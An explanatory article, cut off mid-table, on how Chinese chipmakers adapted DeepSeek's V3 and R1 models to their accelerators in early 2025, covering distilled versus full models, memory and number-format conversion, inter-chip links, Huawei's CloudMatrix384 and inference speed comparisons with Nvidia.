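# Chinese AI chipmakers' support for DeepSeek models in February 2025

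## What the chipmakers announced, and which models they meant

In the first weeks of February 2025, nearly twenty Chinese chip companies announced that their processors could run models from DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. Most could run only small models that DeepSeek had derived from its main one, and some firms got these working in a few hours. Few could yet run the main model, which has 671 billion parameters. In *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"*, a 2 March article for the technology outlet Leiphone, Bao (2025) named four companies that had publicly claimed to do so: Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlunxin. By April 2026, chipmakers had progressed enough for four of them to support DeepSeek's next model, V4, on the day of its release, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

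### Chips, software and export controls

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by multiplying huge tables of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers, and inference uses the finished model to answer questions. Both run on accelerators, processors for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative.

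To run on a chip, a model needs a software stack: a compiler that turns the model's operations into instructions for the chip, a library of ready-made routines for those operations, a way to pass data between chips, and a program that takes in users' requests. Developers write most models for Nvidia's stack, CUDA, first. Other chipmakers then have to get the model running correctly on their own stacks, which the industry calls adaptation.

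US export controls made this work urgent. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in later years. Chinese buyers could no longer count on getting the chips most models were written for. An industry analyst quoted in Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025) said clients used to press Chinese chipmakers about the gap with Nvidia but stopped caring as Nvidia's products grew scarce. In Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026), Rupert Hoogewerf, whose Hurun Report ranks Chinese companies, partly credited the controls for the rise of the country's chip firms.

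Those firms were more likely to catch up in inference than in training. *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article carried by the Malaysian paper The Star, noted that inference chips are lighter and easier to develop than training chips. DeepSeek had also published its models' parameters for anyone to download, so chipmakers could try them without a contract or permission.

### The full model and the distilled ones

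DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3 with further training that makes it reason at length before it answers. Both have 671 billion parameters and use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Each token uses about 37 billion parameters, according to *deepseek大模型生态报告* (2025), a survey by the Chinese research institute CCID (赛迪研究院). Chinese engineers call V3 and R1 at this size the "full-blooded" version.

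Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models based on other companies' models. Four are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two are versions of Meta's Llama, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek had R1 write a large number of answers, then fine-tuned the smaller models on them, which means giving them a short further round of training. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but not its design, so the 7-billion-parameter version has the same layers in the same order as the original Qwen model and needs the same routines to run on a chip.

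This is why adaptation could take only hours. A firm whose chip already ran Qwen or Llama could load the new parameters, check that the answers were correct, and announce support. A chip software engineer, identified by a pseudonym, told Bao that his company's application engineers could easily do this. The full model was harder to adapt. It usually needs several servers working together, it has to send each token to the right experts, and its attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) is DeepSeek's own design. *Chinese Chipmakers Race to Adapt Chips to DeepSeek Chatbot* (Zheng, 2025) cites industry insiders who said that some makers whose chips were less compatible with CUDA had put more than a hundred people on V3 for over a month.

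The names made it easy to confuse the full R1 with its distilled models. On 25 January SCRP (2025), a computing service at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, announced the "DeepSeek-R1 Reasoning Model" to its users. The model was actually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on samples of the full R1's reasoning. SCRP explained this clearly two paragraphs later, but many chipmakers did not make clear which kind of model they meant. Bao noted that some of them specified distilled models while others said only that they were adapting to DeepSeek.

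DeepSeek made smaller, distilled versions of R1 but not of V3, so a company that said its chip ran V3 was claiming the full model. A company that said "R1" might have meant any size from 1.5 billion parameters to 671 billion, and one that said only "DeepSeek" might have meant any DeepSeek model.

The distilled models give worse answers than the full model, but another of Bao's interviewees, who had worked in the chip industry for twenty years, had come to think they were good enough for ordinary chat. A senior engineer told Bao that on a phone or laptop with room for only 7 billion parameters, a distilled model could perform like an ordinary model twice its size.

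### The announcements in order

American firms moved first. AMD supported V3 on its MI300X accelerator by 25 January and Nvidia offered R1 within the following week, 陳 wrote for the Taiwanese financial site Anue. The first Chinese announcement came on Saturday 1 February, during the Lunar New Year holiday, when Huawei's cloud unit and SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that runs models for paying customers, opened V3 and R1 to users of Huawei's Ascend cloud service. SiliconFlow charged 4 yuan per million tokens of input to R1 and 16 yuan per million of output, and less for V3, which it sold at a discount. It had run an earlier DeepSeek model on Nvidia's H100 and switched to Ascend to save money, according to the machine-written digest attached to Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025).

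Huawei Cloud added that the models performed as well as DeepSeek models running on premium GPUs elsewhere in the world. Jiang (2025) observed in *Tech war* that neither company had specified the chips in the service. The companies also did not name the rival GPU or explain what they had measured. In the Chinese wording that 赛迪研究院 reproduced, Huawei Cloud claimed an equal *xiaoguo*, which means "effect" or "result" and can refer to the quality of the answers as well as to speed. Equal speed at equal cost would be a much larger achievement than equal quality, because the same parameters give much the same answers on any chip that computes them correctly.

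In a note on Sunday 2 February, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein called Huawei's integration of the models a "watershed moment". They argued that China's "good enough" chips could now serve competitive models, which would ease the country's reliance on American hardware. *Chinese Chip Makers, Cloud Providers Rush to Embrace Homegrown DeepSeek* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, listed the chips they meant as Ascend and others that Cambricon and Hygon were still planning. The note came one day after Huawei's launch, before outsiders could have learned much about how the service ran. Whether the chips were good enough depends on how many the full model needs and how fast they run it.

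On the same Sunday, Gitee AI, a Shenzhen site that hosts models for developers, put four "DeepSeek-R1-based" models on servers with GPUs from MetaX, a Shanghai designer. These were probably distilled models, since the full R1 comes in only one size. Hygon followed on Monday with V3 and R1 on its accelerators, which it calls DCUs. In a statement published by the Chinese semiconductor news site Laoyaoba, Hygon said the models ran directly on the DCUs with little adaptation, and its engineers spent their time checking accuracy and tuning performance. On Tuesday, Iluvatar CoreX, another Shanghai firm, promised quick access to R1 with the help of partners including Gitee AI.

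Moore Threads, a GPU company whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, was running R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models, through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine. For V3 and R1, it only pledged to open its KUAE computing cluster to them. Reuters dated the announcement to Monday 3 February, while the South China Morning Post and Wu (2025), in *Moore Threads deploys DeepSeek distilled model for high performance AI inference*, dated it to Tuesday, though Reuters and the Post quoted the same line of tribute to DeepSeek. Moore Threads called the small model's performance "excellent" on two of its cards, the MTT S80 and the MTT S4000, but gave no figures, and Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads GPUs allegedly show 'excellent' inference performance with DeepSeek models* concluded that nobody could evaluate the claim.

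Kunlunxin, which began as Baidu's chip department, made the most specific statement of the first week. On 6 February it announced, in a statement carried by Laoyaoba, that its P800 chip ran every version of V3 and R1, including the distilled models, and that one machine with eight P800 cards could run the entire 671-billion-parameter model. On 9 February Huawei's open-source software project, MindSpore (2025), released code and step-by-step instructions for running the full V3 on four Ascend servers, which outsiders could check.

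By then, companies that mainly make chips other than data-centre accelerators were also announcing support. Loongson, known for general-purpose processors (CPUs), said its chips were compatible. On 14 February Black Sesame, which makes chips for cars, announced that it had deployed "the DeepSeek AI model" on its Wudang C1200 family, Gasgoo reported, without specifying which model. Phytium, another CPU maker, claimed support for the entire DeepSeek range, though its solution paired its own processors with Chinese accelerator cards. Its deputy general manager told 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, that the *xiaoguo* was basically the same as on foreign platforms. The same word was used at Huawei's launch, and its use here by a company that does not mainly make accelerators shows how imprecise it is.

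The reported number of chipmakers grew accordingly. *DeepSeek remains tethered to Nvidia ecosystem despite Chinese AI chip support* (Liang and Chen, 2025) counted 16 by 10 February. 陳 reported more than 15 and named 14 besides Huawei, including smaller firms such as Sophgo, Lynxi and TsingMicro, but not Cambricon. In March Bao reported nearly 20. *Chinese AI chipmakers race to support DeepSeek* (Liang and Hsiao) gave the same figure and named the same four companies as supporting the full model. Liang and Hsiao were probably repeating Leiphone's report, so their article is weak confirmation. They also made the claim stronger, writing that the four companies were capable of running the full model, whereas Bao wrote that they had "publicly stated" they had adapted it.

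The table lists the claims of the main firms and a few outliers. Each entry follows the company's own statement where one is available.

| Firm | Date (2025) | Chip | Model claimed | Performance claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with SiliconFlow | 1 February | Ascend; type not stated | V3 and R1, full | Equal to premium GPUs | Jiang |
| Huawei, MindSpore code | 9 February | Ascend, in Atlas 800I A2 servers | V3, full | No figures | MindSpore |
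| MetaX, with Gitee AI | 2 February | MetaX GPU; type not stated | Four R1-based models; sizes not stated | Not stated | The Star |
| Hygon | 3 February | DCU; type not stated | V3 and R1 | Not stated | Asharq Al-Awsat, Laoyaoba |
| Moore Threads | 3 or 4 February | MTT S80 and S4000; KUAE cluster for the full model | 7B distilled model; V3 and R1 pledged | "Excellent"; no figures | Wu, The Star, Tom's Hardware |
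| Iluvatar CoreX | 4 February | Not stated | R1; size not stated | Not stated | The Star |
| Kunlunxin | 6 February | P800 | V3 and R1, full; distilled models | Full model on one eight-card machine; no speed | Laoyaoba |
| Loongson | By 13 February | Not stated | "DeepSeek"; version not stated | Not stated | Zheng |
| Black Sesame | 14 February | Wudang C1200 | "DeepSeek"; version not stated | Not stated | Gasgoo |
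| Phytium | February; day not stated | Phytium CPUs with accelerator cards | All DeepSeek models | Roughly equal to foreign platforms | 中国电子报 |
| Enflame | February; day not stated | Enflame accelerator; type not stated | V3 and R1, full; all six distilled models | No figures | 赛迪研究院 |
| Biren | By 13 February; full model after late February | BR106 series | V3 and R1, full | No figures | Zheng, Laoyaoba |
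| Cambricon | By 2 March | Not stated | Full model | Not stated | Bao |

Not one of these announcements came with a speed in tokens per second, the measure by which a buyer would compare chips.

Three of the firms also claimed to support training. MindSpore published a sample set-up for V3 on 128 Ascend servers, Kunlunxin put the requirement at 32 machines, and Biren at 8 to 16. These numbers can't be used to rank the chips, because Kunlunxin and Biren gave the minimum hardware needed to fit a training run, not how many months the run would take.

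The firms had financial reasons to hurry. Several were preparing to sell shares, and the analyst who spoke to Yicai said such companies "need to tell their stories in the capital market". One of Bao's engineers expected a fast, working version of the full model to improve a firm's chances of listing. Two chip investors doubted it would help much.

### Who had the full model

Published lists of the firms supporting the full model differ. In the last week of February, Chinese trade coverage listed Hygon and Huawei among those firms, and Moore Threads and Biren among the firms supporting distilled models. A week later, Bao included Moore Threads among the firms supporting the full model and did not list Hygon at all.

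Timing can explain the difference for Moore Threads. At the start of February it had a 7-billion-parameter model and a pledge, so the late-February label was fair. Bao's article implies that it claimed to support the full model by 2 March. Laoyaoba (2025) reported that it demonstrated the 671-billion-parameter model live on its KUAE cluster at a China Mobile conference in Suzhou on 10 and 11 April. Timing probably explains the difference for Biren too. Its detailed statement, which Laoyaoba published after DeepSeek released a batch of its own code in late February, covers both training and inference with the full V3. Biren added that it had supported full-model inference before that, but did not say since when.

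Timing does not explain why Bao left out Hygon, which had named V3 a month earlier, at the start of February. Nor does it explain the conflicting accounts of Enflame. 赛迪研究院 credited Enflame in February with supporting the full V3 and R1, but the senior engineer in Bao's article still said it would do so eventually. The most likely explanation is that the four names were never a complete list. In the same article, Bao reported that several unnamed chip companies preparing to go public already had the full model running, though slowly.

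Evidence from users was scarce. The clearest case is Shenzhen University, which ran the full R1 on Ascend and opened it to staff and students at the start of the spring term. The university built the service jointly with Huawei, so it was not a neutral source, but people were using the model every day. There is no comparable record for Cambricon from those weeks; Bao gave neither a date nor a chip for its claim.

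## What the full model demands of a chip

To run the full V3 or R1, a chipmaker needed enough memory to hold 671 billion parameters, a way to compute with the number format DeepSeek published them in, and links that could pass data between chips many times for every token. A small distilled model fits on one chip and uses a common 16-bit format, so running one tests almost none of these requirements.

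### Memory

The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic because each token uses only a small share of the parameters. But different tokens need different parameters, and nobody can know in advance which, so all 671 billion have to sit in the chips' memory.

In an 8-bit format each parameter takes one byte, so the model takes 671 GB, or 1,342 GB in a 16-bit format. AI servers usually hold eight accelerator cards. Huawei's Ascend 910B card has 64 GB of memory, while Bao assumed 96 GB per card in a similar estimate. The table shows how much memory remains after loading the parameters.

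| Cards | Total memory | Left at 8 bits | Left at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 64 GB (one server) | 512 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 × 96 GB (one server) | 768 GB | 97 GB | Does not fit |
| 16 × 64 GB (two servers) | 1,024 GB | 353 GB | Does not fit |
| 16 × 96 GB (two servers) | 1,536 GB | 865 GB | 194 GB |
| 32 × 64 GB (four servers) | 2,048 GB | 1,377 GB | 706 GB |

The chips use the remaining memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in each conversation so that they don't have to be computed again. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. DeepSeek's attention design shrinks it by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow. Even so, the space left for the cache limits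 how many people a machine can serve at once.

Bao reported that the leading Chinese chip companies were running the full model on two servers at INT8 or four at FP16, a 16-bit format. These numbers match the table's figures for 64 GB cards. Firms probably used four servers for the 16-bit version because each layer has 256 experts, which divide evenly among the 32 cards in four servers but not among the 24 in three. Three servers would have had enough memory, with 194 GB left. Huawei's MindSpore instructions of 9 February also called for four servers.

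Sellers of complete machines arrived at similar configurations. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, offers one server with eight Ascend 910B cards for distilled models of up to 70 billion parameters, and at least two servers for the full R1 at INT8. The 2026 support list for MindIE-LLM, Huawei's program for serving models, still specifies 16 cards of the same generation for V3 and R1, or eight newer cards with two processor dies each. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model runs on a single card. V3.2, a later DeepSeek model of the same size as V3, needs 32 of the older cards, so the parameter count determines only the minimum number of cards.

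Kunlunxin's claim to run the full model on one eight-card machine fits the same arithmetic. In a statement carried by Laoyaoba, the company said the P800 supported 8-bit inference and had 20% to 50% more memory than comparable mainstream GPUs, but did not give the capacity. The P800 probably has 96 GB, since that is 20% more than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800 and 50% more than the 64 GB of the 910B.

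That makes the claim believable, though memory would be tight. About 12 GB per card would remain for users' conversations and everything else, and Bao called such a machine "barely enough". An advantage is that all the traffic between its chips would stay inside one server. A company with 64 GB cards had to join several servers, which is harder, before it could demonstrate the full model at all.

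### FP8 and the ways around it

DeepSeek used FP8 for much of V3's training and published the parameters only in that format, along with a script for converting them to BF16. A chip with native FP8 support has circuits that multiply FP8 numbers directly. Nvidia has sold such chips since the H100 in 2022. Bao's sources said no Chinese AI chip, including those launched in 2024, had native support.

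An FP8 number of the kind DeepSeek uses has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. It can reach 448, but having so few digits leaves wide gaps between large values, and the next value below 448 is 416. Most of a model's parameters are much smaller than 1, so storing them directly would waste most of this range. DeepSeek therefore divides each table of parameters into blocks of 128 by 128 and stores a number called a scale with each block, according to its notes on the file format. Multiplying a stored value by its block's scale gives back the parameter.

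Suppose a block had only four parameters, stored as 448, −96, 20 and 3, with a scale of 0.001. Their real values would be 0.448, −0.096, 0.020 and 0.003.

An engineer expands them to BF16 by running a program that does these four multiplications and writes each result as a 16-bit number. BF16 has a wide enough range to need no scale, and its rounding error is less than 0.4%. But the model doubles to 1,342 GB, so it needs more servers, and the chips must read twice as much data from memory to produce each token. Zuo and colleagues note that memory bandwidth often limits this stage of inference.

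Converting to INT8 keeps the model at 671 GB. INT8 numbers are whole numbers from −128 to 127. The program divides the largest of the expanded values, 0.448, by 127 to get a new scale of about 0.00353. It then divides every value by this scale and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

| Stored in FP8 | Real value | Stored in INT8 | Value recovered from INT8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
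| 448 | 0.448 | 127 | 0.448 | None |
| −96 | −0.096 | −27 | −0.0952 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.020 | 6 | 0.0212 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.0035 | 18% |

Rounding distorts the small values most, and one unusually large value makes this worse. If the block also contained 4.48, the scale would be ten times larger and 0.003 would round to zero. A careful conversion has to handle such outliers.

Zuo and colleagues describe how they did this for R1 without retraining it. They used INT8 for the large multiplications that take most of the time and left sensitive parts, such as some normalisation steps, in 16 or 32 bits. Before rounding, they applied transformations that spread extreme values more evenly without changing what the layer computes. They also searched for the best scale *s* for each table, using

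*s*\* = argmin‖*Q*(*W*·*s*)(*s*⁻¹·*X*) − *WX*‖

Here *W* stands for the parameters, *X* for the values coming into the layer and *Q* for rounding to INT8. Multiplying *W* by *s* and dividing *X* by *s* would cancel out if there were no rounding. Rounding introduces an error that depends on *s*, and the search picks the *s* that gives the result closest to the original. The search runs once, before the model goes into service, so it does not slow down answers.

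The team then compared its INT8 version of R1 on Ascend with DeepSeek's official online service on 16 benchmarks in English, Chinese, mathematics and programming. The INT8 version scored lower on 11 and higher on five. Its largest deficit was 0.73 points, on a Chinese test of factual questions, and its largest lead was 2.13 points, on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model by two points, so that lead probably reflects noise or differences in set-up. The smaller deficits may come from chance or a slight loss of quality, but they rule out a large loss on these tests.

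This is good evidence about a single conversion, done by a well-staffed team and tested after the February rush. The team checked its own work and skipped three of the benchmarks on DeepSeek's list, two because they needed GPT-4 as the judge and one because no automatic scoring script was readily available. Nobody published a comparable check for most of the chips in the February announcements.

The chip veteran in Bao's article who came to like the distilled models thought the missing FP8 support showed that many people making AI chips in China "do not understand AI". Huawei's Ascend 910 supports only 16-bit formats and INT8 for this kind of work, but it still served R1 in 8 bits at close to the official quality. For inference, then, the lack of FP8 mainly meant extra work. Engineers at Chinese firms had to convert and recheck each new model, while H100 owners could use DeepSeek's FP8 file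 directly.

### DeepSeek's move towards Chinese chips

In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, which has the same structure as V3 but uses a different format for its scales. According to the model's documentation, DeepSeek trained it with UE8M0 scales for both parameters and intermediate values. The name means unsigned, with eight bits for the exponent and none for digits, so a scale can only be a power of two. The parameters themselves are still ordinary FP8 numbers, although "UE8M0 FP8" appears in headlines as if it were one format.

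In the example above, a scale of 0.001 would no longer be possible, and the nearest choices would be 1/1,024 and 1/512. These scales are less precise, but each needs one byte instead of four, and a chip can apply it by adjusting the exponent instead of doing a full multiplication.

DeepSeek said it had tailored the format for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to DIGITIMES's *Chipping away at H20*. But IT Services Circle's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips* traces the format to a 2023 specification from the Open Compute Project, a hardware group whose founders include Meta, Intel and Rackspace. A Chinese company that built chips for V3.1 would therefore also be following an international standard.

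V3.1 brought little benefit to the chips already in use. vLLM-Ascend's *DeepSeek V3.1*, a guide to running the model on Huawei's chips, lists a BF16 version, an 8-bit conversion and a version with 4-bit parameters. The 4-bit parameters would take about 336 GB and fit on a single server of eight 64 GB cards, but they would be rounded more coarsely. Huawei's support list nevertheless specifies 16 such cards for V3.1.

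Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chip, the Ascend 950PR, would support FP8 natively, including the version with power-of-two scales. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released an Ascend edition of DeepGEMM, the multiplication library that its V3.1 documentation cites for details of the scale format. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the release as part of a trade between Huawei, which has chips but no leading AI lab to prove them, and DeepSeek, which has models but cannot buy enough computing power.

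### Why the links between chips matter

Of V3's 61 layers, 58 contain experts. Each of these 58 layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. In each one, a small routing module scores the routed experts for each token and picks eight.

The experts are on different chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism. At each of these layers, a token's home chip has to send the token (by now a list of 7,168 numbers) to the chips holding its eight experts, a step called dispatch. Those chips then send back their results, a step called combine, and the home chip adds them together, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

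A layer cannot start until the previous one has finished, so every new token takes 116 such trips in sequence. A delay of 100 microseconds on each would add nearly 12 milliseconds per token. The trips also carry a lot of data. In Huawei's implementation, each copy of a token takes 7.5 KB on the way out and 14 KB on the way back. With eight experts in each of 58 layers, that is about 10 MB per token if all its experts are on other chips.

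A senior engineer told Bao that connecting several servers was the first difficulty in adapting the full model. The engineer said Nvidia had its fast NVLink connections, while Chinese companies had to connect their servers with InfiniBand or Ethernet, two standard kinds of network, and faced long delays. Another engineer thought Moore Threads and MetaX were better placed than most.

DeepSeek itself, however, served V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800 servers that used NVLink only inside each server and InfiniBand between them, as Zuo and colleagues describe. It split each batch of requests in two and computed on one half while data for the other was in transit. An ordinary network could therefore support an efficient service, but only with software that kept the chips computing during much of the data transfer.

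DeepSeek also used far more chips than it needed to hold the model. To generate text, it spread the experts over 144 GPUs in 18 servers, with two routed experts per layer on each GPU. On 16 cards, each card would have to hold 16 per layer. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory before using them, so a chip that holds fewer experts has less to read, and requests from many users can share each read. A chipmaker that ran the full model on two servers had shown that the model fitted and gave answers, but not that its chips could run the arrangement that made DeepSeek's own service cheap.

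Routing also makes the load uneven, because some experts receive more tokens than others at any moment. DeepSeek kept 32 extra copies of experts in each layer to spread the work. In earlier models without experts, every token followed the same path. Bao's article describes the changing routes as a new problem for Chinese chip companies.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix384

Huawei designed the network between servers to be almost as fast as the one inside them. Its CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 general-purpose processors in a single machine that fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, and the other four hold switches. Any chip can send data directly to any other over Huawei's Unified Bus network. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers, rather than within one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond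 of delay.

This lets Huawei spread the experts even more thinly than DeepSeek did. Each Ascend 910 contains two dies, and the team used 160 chips, or 320 dies, to generate text with R1. At every layer with experts, each die holds one expert. The 256 routed experts take up 256 dies, extra copies of some of these take up 32, and copies of the shared expert take up the other 32. A separate set of chips processes users' prompts.

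The software makes each trip faster in several ways. A chip converts a token to INT8 before sending it, which nearly halves the data on the way out. Its processor cores write directly into another chip's memory, avoiding a transfer engine that is slow to start. Each die also reserves about 645 MB in advance for incoming data, so it doesn't have to stop and allocate memory whenever the routes change.

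With experts spread over 256 dies and 128 tokens on each, one dispatch and one combine together took 301 microseconds, compared with 554 on H800 GPUs using DeepSeek's own communication library. Over 58 layers, that adds up to about 17 milliseconds, compared with 32 on the H800s, before either system overlaps communication with computation. The figures come from Huawei's own team, which also found that the effective bandwidth of dispatch fell from 71 to 54 GB per second as the number of dies rose from eight to 256.

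Chip for chip, Huawei's links are slower than Nvidia's best. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a Huawei presentation, compares CloudMatrix with Nvidia's NVL72, a machine that joins 72 newer GPUs, and lists 2.8 terabytes per second per chip for Huawei and 1.8 for Nvidia. But it also gives a total of 269 terabytes per second for the Huawei machine, which is only 0.7 for each of its 384 chips. The 2.8 is probably in terabits, counted in one direction. Each Huawei chip also has less than half the memory bandwidth of its Nvidia counterpart, 3.2 terabytes per second against 7.9. CloudMatrix makes up for this by putting more than five times as many chips on one network.

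SiliconFlow, Huawei's partner in the 1 February service, helped build and test the R1 system on CloudMatrix384. It is unknown whether that service already ran on such a machine.

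## How fast the chips ran DeepSeek, and what buyers chose

Engineers measure a chip's speed on a language model in two ways. Speed per user is how many tokens per second one person sees in an answer. Throughput per chip is how many tokens per second the chip produces for all its users together. A chip that produces 20 tokens per second for each of 100 people has a speed per user of 20 and a throughput of 2,000, so one chip's speed per user can't be meaningfully compared with another's throughput.

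Each request also has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens together, and in decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill largely determines how long a user waits for the first token, and decode determines how fast the rest follow. Engineers usually give decode speed as time per output token, so 50 milliseconds means 20 tokens per second for each user. A chip can process far more tokens per second in prefill than in decode, so each stage needs its own throughput figure.

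A service can raise its throughput by handling more requests at once, but then each user waits longer for every token.

### Ten tokens per second in early 2025

According to Bao, the leading Chinese firms ran the full DeepSeek model at 10 tokens per second in early 2025, using 32 cards at FP16 or 16 at INT8. They were aiming for 25 tokens per second by the end of February, which Bao put at about a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Several companies preparing to go public reached 10 tokens per second or fewer. Bao also mentioned reports that publicly listed Chinese chipmakers had already reached 25 in computing centres, but did not name them.

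Bao wrote that about 20 tokens per second is enough for normal reading and that most people accept a wait of 1 to 1.4 seconds for the first token. By those standards, the leading firms had a working model, but it was too slow to be pleasant to use.

Bao's sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test conditions. The comparison with reading suggests that 10 tokens per second is the speed for each user, but Bao did not say how many people the cards were serving. At that speed, 16 cards would produce about 0.6 tokens per second per card if they served one person and about 63 if they served 100. The comparison with the H100 is equally imprecise, because a single H100 has too little memory to hold the full model and Bao did not say how many were used together.

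A rough calculation suggests that reading from memory took at most about a quarter of the time the chips spent on each token. At 10 tokens per second, each token takes 100 milliseconds. Generating one token for one user at INT8 requires the cards to read about 37 GB of parameters. Bao did not name the chips, but they may have been Ascend 910Bs. The later 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void*, so a 910B should read about half as fast, or 1.6 terabytes per second. At that speed, the cards would read the parameters in about 23 milliseconds even if they took turns instead of reading in parallel. Most of the other 77 milliseconds probably went to sending data between chips and to software that engineers had not yet tuned.

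Someone who worked at a computing centre gave Bao a harsher estimate. They said an unnamed Chinese card ran DeepSeek at only a few per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, and would reach about 10% even after tuning.

### The claim of 60% of an H100

A much more favourable claim circulated in early 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of the H100's inference performance. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traced the claim to an article on AGI Hunt, a WeChat account, and gave DeepSeek's finding as "up to" 60%.

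Other versions omitted the "up to". Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reported 60% and attributed the figure to DeepSeek researchers. The chief executive of PPIO, a Chinese cloud company, also called it a DeepSeek test result in an interview summarised in ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*. TrendForce (2025) cited reports of 60–70% in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware still attributed the figure to "earlier DeepSeek testing" in 2026.

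None of these accounts states the DeepSeek model, the number format, the number of users, the response time, or whether the test measured prefill or decode. ChinAI warned that some comparisons between Chinese and Nvidia chips do not specify whether the full model or a distilled one was running. XPU.pub noted that the original reports had disappeared and that 60% was in line with the ratio of the two chips' peak BF16 speeds. The 60% figure may therefore reflect the chips' specifications more than any test with DeepSeek.

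The higher range is even less reliable. The reports that TrendForce relayed put the 910C's peak at 320 TFLOPS (trillions of calculations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, about a third of the H100's.

### A test by a government institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, began testing DeepSeek on Chinese hardware in February 2025. The first product to pass was a machine with eight Kunlunxin P800 cards, according to a company statement of 1 April reposted in AMEYA360's *昆仑芯P800×DeepSeekV3/R1,国产AI芯片首发* (2025).

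The academy assesses whether a system supports the model, how well it performs in online and offline use, and what functions the product offers. Kunlunxin said its machine had passed the support assessment, and that it ran the full V3 and R1, matched the accuracy in DeepSeek's technical report and handled long prompts. In its statement, the company did not specify how long the prompts were or how closely the scores matched.

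An outside body had therefore checked Kunlunxin's February claim that one eight-card machine could run the full model. Most of the chipmakers could not show such a check. The statement gave no speed, although the academy's method covers performance with different numbers of users and prompt lengths. Later that month Kunlunxin announced a cabinet of 32 or 64 cards and claimed 13 times the inference efficiency per card, but again gave no figure in tokens per second.

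### Huawei's results with R1

Huawei published much more detail. In June 2025 Zuo and colleagues reported results for the full R1 at INT8 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix384, with 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. In prefill, the default system reached 5,655 tokens per second per chip on prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Their headline figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes the work spreads perfectly evenly over the experts.

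In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second while handling 96 requests at once. Each token took 49.4 milliseconds, so each user would see about 20 tokens per second. Faster answers reduced throughput. At 14.9 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second for each user, a chip could handle only eight requests at once and produced 538 tokens per second.

These decode results depend partly on the team's assumption that 70% of R1's token guesses would be correct. R1 can guess an extra token at each step and check it in the next, and a correct guess saves a step.

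In August 2025 Huawei's xDeepServe team, in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reported 2,400 tokens per second per chip in decode, using 144 chips. One pass through the model took about 93 milliseconds, with a gap of about 2 before the next. About 90% of the extra guesses were correct, so each pass produced an average of 1.9 tokens per request. Dividing 95 milliseconds by 1.9 gives 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second for each user. Each of a chip's two dies handled 60 requests:

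2 dies × 60 requests × 20 tokens per second = 2,400 tokens per second

With the 70% assumed in June, each pass would have produced 1.7 tokens and throughput would have been about 2,150. The August requests also had shorter prompts, of 2,000 tokens, and the chips had processed all the prompts before decoding began. Part of the improvement since June therefore came from more favourable conditions.

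The xDeepServe paper also reports on a production workload, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens and answers averaging 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and then received one every 34.8 milliseconds, or about 29 per second. That meets both of Bao's standards for a comfortable service. The workload ran on 128 chips, but the paper does not give their throughput.

### Comparisons with Nvidia

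Zuo and colleagues compared their decode results with published ones for Nvidia's H800 and H100. The table adds Huawei's August result.

| System | Tokens per second per chip | Time per token | Requests per chip | Tokens of context | Tokens per second per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek's own service | 1,850 | About 50 ms | Not stated | 4,989 | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 2,325 | About 50 ms | 128 | 4,096 | 1.17 |
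| H100, with the SGLang serving program | 2,172 | About 56 ms | 128 | 4,000 | 1.10 |
| Ascend 910, June 2025 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms | 96 | 4,096 | 1.29 |
| Ascend 910C, August 2025 | 2,400 | 50 ms | 120 | 2,000 to 4,000 | Not stated |

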